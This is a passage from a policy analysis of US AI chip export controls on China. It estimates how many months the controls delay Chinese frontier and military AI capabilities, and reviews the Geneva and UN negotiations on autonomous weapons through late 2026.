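Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s would also exceed the limit. If 750 H100s run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, they perform

750 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a tenth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. But training methods have improved since then, and DeepSeek needed only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3.

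| Task | Compute needed | With 750 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Train the detector for a small attack drone | 2.7 × 10^18 operations | 9 seconds |
| Search a day's satellite images of a million square kilometres | 3 × 10^18 operations | 10 seconds |
| Run DeepSeek-V3 | 16 H100s per copy | About 46 copies at once |
| Train a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 operations | About 4 months |
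| Train a model with 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | About 11 years |

The threshold therefore allows an army to do almost everything it might want with AI except train a frontier model or run one on a very large scale. Forty-six copies of a language model are enough for a headquarters, and probably for a sizeable hacking campaign if the model is good enough. A military customer would still have to hide its identity, because other American rules forbid supplying chips for military intelligence, whatever the amount of compute.

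The limit may also be looser than the calculation suggests. A developer that trains mostly with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, can get up to twice as many operations out of the same TPP as one that uses 16-bit numbers. Unlike the threshold for single chips, which becomes stricter over time, a fixed limit on total compute also becomes looser as improved methods let developers train better models with the same number of operations. If methods improve threefold a year, 750 H100s will be able to train as good a model in two years as about 6,750 can today.

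### Rentals the rule does not reach

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States. Chips in Texas have not been exported, so a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia could, under this rule, rent the same number in Texas. National Law Review points out this gap. American cloud companies may refuse such customers for fear of Congress, and the government can investigate a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia, but neither is a ban.

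A Chinese customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres run by different companies, and none of the centres would exceed the limit. If the customer combined all 7,500 chips for one training run, BIS would probably regard the centres as linked. BIS would have a weaker case if the customer used each group of chips for a separate job, such as a small experiment or an attack on a different target.

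BIS anticipated the use of a middleman. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also counts compute that a company from another country uses to train models for a Chinese company or to supply models to one. The data centre would have to find out what its customer does with the finished models, which is much harder than finding out who owns the customer.

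Permitting rentals has some advantages for a government that wants an agreement with China. The chips stay in a known building, and the operator can measure how much each customer uses and cut a customer off if talks fail. Nobody can do that with a smuggled chip, and a total ban on renting would increase demand for smuggled chips. But the operator can't take back a model that a customer has already trained and sent home.

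### Open-weight models

An army doesn't need to train its own model if it can download an open-weight one, whose parameters the developer has published. The PLA has shown a strong interest in such models. CSET found requests for DeepSeek systems, and Reuters also saw a dozen military tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Like the other tenders, these do not show whether any unit relies on such a system.

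The Chinese military can also use foreign models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce this once someone had downloaded the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 26 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a single H100.

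American export rules have never covered published models. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The November 2026 rule removed that requirement, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which observers saw as a big step towards matching the best closed models. A ban would affect American businesses that use these models, but it would not stop the PLA from using them.

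Chip controls can still slow this supply by delaying the next models that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that both companies, along with MiniMax and Ant Group, developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Singh. If so, they depend on hardware that they can only rent or smuggle. But companies outside China also publish open-weight models, so the controls cannot hold the PLA below the level of the best one from any country.

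### Distillation

A company that cannot afford a frontier training run can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the long trial and error that led to good answers.

DeepSeek measured the benefit in January 2025, using its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher. It trained two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained by large-scale trial and error solved 47 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt, while the version trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers, solved 73 per cent.

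Training on the examples is also cheap. A model takes about six operations per parameter to learn from each token, or fragment of a word. If each example has 5,000 tokens and the model goes through them all twice, the training takes

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 800,000 × 5,000 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations.

One Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which would need about three days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Producing the answers also takes compute, but if the teacher model belongs to an American company, that work runs on the company's own chips.

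American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. A House committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had extracted capabilities from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, only about 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, and its *2028* (2026) describes compute as the most important ingredient in developing AI, so the company has an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. Its count of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

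Distillation has limits that matter for military use. The student model copies only what the teacher model outputs, so a teacher that refuses to write malicious code supplies few examples of it. The student also needs a capable base model, which still takes a large amount of compute to train. The copying has to be repeated whenever the American company releases a better model.

Neither the chip controls nor the November 2026 rule prevents a Chinese company from querying a model that runs in an American data centre. For now, the obstacles come from American developers, who may close suspicious accounts, hide the steps of a model's reasoning or keep their strongest models for customers they have checked.

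## How much later China reaches each capability

By late 2026 Chinese developers were using smuggled, rented and domestic chips, as well as the outputs of American models. The third premise is that the controls still delay China's armed forces in reaching each capability, and by enough to matter. Several institutes have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones, but it is harder to work out how much of that gap comes from the controls.

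### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. On average, that date was four months earlier. The comparison included models from any country, but the highest-scoring open-weight models in those months were Chinese.

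The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

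The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, found a longer lag. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, using nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI treats models like pupils sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

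CAISI then finds the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit all the results. It converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

The gap varied widely between tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. DeepSeek had reported results that put its model level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results.

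The estimates of four and eight months differ partly because each group counts the lag differently. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points, which is between GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier moved past Kimi K2.6's score, and eight if counted from GPT-5, the American model that Kimi K2.6 had matched. The longer count suits the argument about rules better because it measures how long the United States had the capability first.

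Later tests found somewhat shorter lags. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking, and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten at a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take an expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attack. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between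 January and September 2025. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that American models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in hacking for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Measured by | Chinese or open model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model each day | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
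| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which outsiders can't include in a comparison.

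### Headlines and presidents

Other claims about the gap vary far more than the measurements do. In July 2026 Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of web design, at a time when policymakers were taking comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released newer models. The gap will nearly always look smaller on the day a Chinese model comes out than it does two months later.

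Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than at web design. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did for about 20 of the flaws. The assessment does not convert these results into months.

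Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It compared DeepSeek's 81.1 points with Anthropic's 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench. Such percentages are a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. On Artificial Analysis's index seven weeks later, the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one had 65, a gap of 28 per cent.

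President Trump made the opposite claim after his summit with Xi Jinping in September. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, adding that some people said two years. He cited no measurement. A year is possible if the gap really is twice as large on private tests, or if he was thinking of unreleased models, but no published measurement reaches a year. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or even winning.

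### Why the lag is not the delay

China trailed the United States in AI before the chip controls existed. OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Huawei presented PanGu-α, the first Chinese language model of at least that size, eleven months later, in April 2021. That was a year and a half before the United States restricted AI chip exports to all of China, although Huawei was already under American sanctions. Size is a crude measure of ability, but there is no sign that the lag was shorter then than now.

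The controls may have delayed China even though a simple before-and-after comparison would show no delay. Since 2021, Chinese companies have spent far more on AI, hired many more researchers and learned to train on the output of American models. Without the controls, those changes might have closed the gap completely, but nobody can observe what would have happened if China had kept buying Nvidia's best chips.

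The measured lag suggests a maximum for the delay caused by the controls, because the delay cannot be longer than the lag unless China would have overtaken the United States without them. For general models, the maximum is about eight months, or perhaps a year if the published measurements are too low.

A sudden change in the rules should help show how much chip restrictions delay China, because other influences on the lag would have little time to change. The November 2026 rule on rented chips came close to such a test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

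If the rule alone did this, it would add three to six months of delay. But the article is dated 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had until February to get a licence. Its nine-month figure is a forecast, though the postponed releases may be real. American companies were also making their models harder to copy at the time, which the article gives as a reason for the nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index in a way that lowered the Chinese scores.

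### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models and blamed having less training compute. A month later Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American companies could devote large amounts of compute to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers.

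The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model because it could not complete training on Huawei's chips and had to return to Nvidia's. This is better evidence of delay than a general complaint because it links one product's delay to one cause, but the report relied on unnamed sources and DeepSeek did not confirm it.

These companies have some reason to exaggerate. A chip shortage is an acceptable excuse for a weak model, and a developer who wants Beijing to allow imports has to show that domestic chips are not good enough. Still, the companies' statements fit what outsiders know about China's supply, and DeepSeek made one of them in a technical report that other researchers would check. These statements make it unlikely that there is no delay.

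### From a test score to a weapon

These figures are for models alone, which armed forces still have to integrate into their systems. A detector has to work with a particular camera. A planning system has to work with secret databases, and officers have to trust it. If integration takes the PLA two years whichever model it uses, a five-month delay in the model also delays the weapon by five months, unless something else, such as an engine, is already holding it up.

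Hacking needs the least extra work, because an attacker with a capable model already has most of the weapon. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The same report shows why a lag may not protect anyone, since a model six months behind the best can still break into a browser that millions of people have not yet updated.

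### China's supply of compute

Epoch AI's figures for smuggling imply that the world had AI chips equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate for China in late 2026 was 2.8 million, or 4 million including rented chips, which is 13 to 18 per cent of the 2025 world total. The world's stock has grown since then, so China's share is lower, at 6 to 9 per cent if the total doubled during 2026.

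Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. The 750,000 chips reported for 2026 would together have less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity of its American competitors' output, according to Bresnick's essay for Perry World House. If Feith's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output counts the same chips, each has between a quarter and three quarters of the computing capacity of an H100.

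One of two limits on this output is China's lack of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC, the Shanghai company that manufactures Huawei's processors, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which Bresnick calls highly inefficient. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's AI processors came out working, up from 20 per cent a year before.

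A wafer has room for roughly 80 processors of this size, so SMIC gets about 32 good ones from each. It would need around 23,000 wafers to make 750,000 chips, or twice as many wafers if each chip contains two processors. At the earlier success rate, the same wafers would have produced half as many chips. SMIC can therefore raise its output considerably without buying new machines if it increases the share of processors that work.

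The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all of it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 250,000 chips, a third of the reported total. Memory for the rest would have to come from stockpiles, smuggling or Huawei itself, which announced its own memory in 2025. Bresnick agrees that Chinese companies have made advances in this memory but sees little progress in replacing foreign lithography machines.

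### Does the shortage teach China to do without?

Critics of the controls argue that a chip shortage makes Chinese companies find efficient methods and gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have won. If so, these responses shorten the delay the controls cause, and could even leave China ahead of where it would have been without the controls.

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made an early case that better software was overcoming the hardware limits, and that Washington would have to ban one chip after another without much effect. They examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent published in November 2024. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that was then legal to export. The company used only part of the model for each token, calculated with low-precision numbers, and spread the model over many chips with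 free software from Microsoft.

Their example is weaker than it looks, because they put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, when by TPP it is about 15 per cent (2,368 against 15,832). The H20's strength is its large memory, which is most useful for running a finished model. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes around 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or three months on 4,700 H20s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 195,000 H20s at the same speed. Tencent showed that a company can replace strong chips with a larger number of weak ones, but its run used a tenth of the compute OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4 a year and a half earlier.

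Newer models are better evidence for the critics. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, though the second figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, scores 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, so Moonshot came close with about an eleventh of the compute, less than six months later. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and both sides use equally good methods, an 11-fold gap in compute should cause a lag of more than ten months. Moonshot evidently got more from each operation, whether through better methods, by training on other models' answers, or by doing especially well on the benchmarks.

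Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues from cases like this that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits "rather than being inhibited by them". It cites DeepSeek's efficient use of memory and training on artificial data, as well as Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with a 5G connection that American controls were meant to prevent. But it accepts that the controls limit the compute Chinese companies have.

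Efficient methods offset a chip shortage only if they help the side with fewer chips more than the other side. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, so an American company with ten times the chips can adopt them too. Chinese companies would also have improved their methods without any controls, since cheaper models are valuable in any market. Only the additional improvement caused by scarcity can be attributed to the controls, and none of these cases shows how large it was.

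In reply to the part of the objection about domestic chips, Bresnick argues that strict controls would now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency but would slow its AI. China's leaders identified semiconductors as a weakness more than a decade ago, well before the controls, and put tens of billions of dollars into the industry. They know that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a pause in the controls would not persuade them to stop investing. Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their machines at home.

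This argument is convincing about government money in 2026, but less so about the first years of the controls, when Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy an inferior chip from Huawei until Nvidia's became scarce. Their orders brought Huawei revenue and engineers who learned to program its chips, and subsidies are a poor replacement for either. So the controls probably sped up China's development of its own chips somewhat, but Huawei still makes too few to replace the chips China lost.

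### How Washington shortened the delay

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay below the October 2023 export thresholds. The US administration restricted it in April 2025, and H20 sales reached $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month. The administration reversed the restriction in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October, or around 4,000 chips at $12,000 each.

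In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 exports to China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), the government decides on exports case by case, sellers must check their customers to prevent military use, these exports may not exceed half the amount sold to American customers, and Washington collects 25 per cent of the price.

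No H200 had reached China under these terms by 26 February 2026, according to Brookings, because American security reviews were still under way and Chinese import rules were not ready. Bresnick wrote in mid-June that Beijing had still not approved imports. Beijing was considering the H200 for advanced research while telling laboratories to run finished models on Chinese chips. At least part of China's shortage in those months was therefore Beijing's own choice, and a study that compared Chinese and American models would wrongly count it as an effect of the controls.

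Large sales of H200s to China would noticeably shorten the delay. If China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s and effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the first million H200s would cut the delay by about 1.4 months, and a second million would cut it by another month.

The Brookings commentary argues for selling chips to China. Its author thought the strictest controls made sense if superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, was only a few years away, because a short delay could then decide who got it first. But the author also thought that progress had slowed, that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that Z.ai had trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips. On that view, the controls shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Huawei. Jake Sullivan, who had helped design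 the controls, called Trump's decision "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage.

The claim that progress is slowing has held up poorly. Two months after the commentary appeared, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability, in two American models. The commercial argument doesn't depend on that claim and is stronger, but only if Chinese companies would otherwise buy similar quantities of chips from Huawei, which can't yet make that many. Rules on military AI don't depend on superintelligence. A few months' delay in China reaching a model that can break into computer networks has some value to negotiators even if nothing more powerful follows.

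### An estimate of the delay

A rough estimate depends on how much compute China would have had without the controls. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in August 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share, it might now have around 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, rather than the 5 to 10 per cent it has. That would mean the controls have cut its compute by a factor of two to four. The true factor could be lower, because American companies have increased their spending so fast that China's share might have fallen anyway.

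The table converts these factors into months, with the frontier's training compute growing fivefold a year and three rates of improvement in methods.

| China's compute without controls | Methods improve 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the present amount | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Three times | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Four times | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |

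The controls therefore delay China's most advanced general models by roughly two to eight months, with four or five as the best single guess. A delay of four or five months is consistent with the measured lags, because it is below the maximum of about eight months and leaves a few months that China would have trailed anyway. A delay of more than a year is very unlikely, because it would mean that China would be well ahead of the United States without the controls. No delay at all is also unlikely, given the size of the shortage and what developers say about it. The evidence is too thin to support much confidence in any particular number within the range.

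Among military uses, the full estimated delay applies only to hacking with a frontier model. If China's share of compute stays the same, each new capability arrives about five months late, and negotiators cannot carry unused months over to the next one.

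## What states have negotiated since 2022, and how long it took

A delay of four or five months helps arms control only if governments agree on something before it ends. That is the fourth premise, and the past four years of diplomacy test it. While the chip controls have applied, governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva and written voluntary principles at a series of summits. The United States and China have also held direct talks.

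### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The longest talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. They make rules for a new kind of weapon by adopting a protocol, and because they decide by consensus, any party can block one. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind by a war.

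Diplomats first discussed autonomous weapons there in May 2014. After three years of informal meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts took over. By 2019 it had agreed on 11 nonbinding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and at the one in December 2021 they could not agree to negotiate anything stronger.

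In November 2023, a year after the chip controls began, the parties gave the group its next task. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the experts were to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which meant setting out what the rules might contain while leaving open whether they would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for more a month earlier, when he called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, as reported by Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

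Support for negotiations then grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By the end of a session in March 2026, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists 66 of them as parties to the CCW, just over half its membership. Because the CCW works by consensus, this growth in support did little to bring an agreement closer. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm arms control institute, found some common ground among states and thought that progress would depend on "more political will and leadership".

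### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group reached consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to diplomats the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains an automatic transcript of that meeting. The agreed elements include a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on who is accountable.

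The group had struggled for years to agree on the definition, which classifies a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained how to treat a weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets". If a crew fires a missile at a particular column of tanks, people have chosen the targets, so the missile does not count as autonomous. If the crew sends a drone to attack whatever tanks it finds, the drone selects the targets and the definition covers it.

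It is harder to say what the elements forbid. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, would have prohibited attacks on civilians with these weapons and barred states from making or acquiring any that cannot be used lawfully. But the laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians with any weapon. France's delegate said the final version contains clear prohibitions, while Austria's complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Both could be right if most of the remaining text restates existing law.

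Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding. Its delegate stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that wherever "must" appears in the text, it refers to duties a state already has. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed new rules in a working paper for the session (ICRC, 2026). These would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. According to A News, the ICRC again urged states on 21 November to ban the first kind and restrict the others.

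### The conference of November 2026

Two plans for turning the elements into a treaty were circulating before the Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, whose committee would handle the subject, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) describes both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* and notes that the United States and Russia had made clear they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

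The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, in the last hours, refused to accept the word "negotiate". Shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, according to A News. All 128 parties accepted the mandate, which commits them to more meetings but does not ban any weapon.

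Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. She is right, but Russia blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026 and could block "binding" just as easily in 2028.

Counts of the states that wanted a treaty range from more than 95 to more than 100. Sources disagree more about which states opposed one. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, names the United States, Russia and Israel, and attributes the weak outcome mainly to Russia. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report in Romanian, adds South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany. Türkiye's inclusion is consistent with its own statement that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. France's inclusion is doubtful, because its delegate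 said in September that the country could accept a mandate to negotiate, and the same Guardian report describes European and NATO states as supporting a protocol or at least open to one. Diplomats also told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise.

The Guardian put China among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. China's statement in September was vaguer. Its delegate welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not mention binding rules. China had gone further in 2018, when it told the group that it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. As long as Russia and the United States object, China can be open to a protocol without risking having to obey one, so its position in Geneva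 is weak evidence of what it would sign.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few governments cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions are nonbinding recommendations. Since 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted every autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
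| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote counts have hardly changed, while the resolutions have become more demanding. The first resolution put lethal autonomous weapons on the General Assembly's agenda, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The second set up talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 the committee wanted the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against.

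China abstained in 2023 and was not among the opponents in 2026. The United States moved the other way, voting for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 under President Biden and against later ones. The government that withholds the chips now opposes the treaty that most other governments want to negotiate, which complicates the argument that the controls gain time for rules.

### The voluntary texts

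The United States has preferred texts that are not legally binding. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. After consulting other governments, the United States published a final version that November with the first few dozen endorsements. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most American allies but not China or Russia.

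States that endorse the declaration promise to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate AI systems, test the systems, and keep the ability to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon. The February draft had a sentence about human control over nuclear weapons, which the November version left out.

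The Hague summit produced a "Call to Action" of its own, and governments held two more summits in the series.

| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Declaration of the A Coruña summit, Spain, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

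Russia endorsed none of the four. The Call to Action, the only one that both the United States and China accepted, was little more than an invitation to discuss the subject. The more specific Blueprint called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. China sent a representative to Seoul but did not sign it. Of the 85 countries that attended at A Coruña, 35 signed a list of 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command, Reuters reported.

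So support fell during the three years when, according to the argument for the controls, governments should have been using their extra time. The decline may have had little to do with military AI. By 2026 many European governments were unsure of their relations with Washington, and some may have hesitated to sign a text the United States had declined to sign. But the same hesitation would have affected any agreement in those years.

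### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the two governments issued no joint text.

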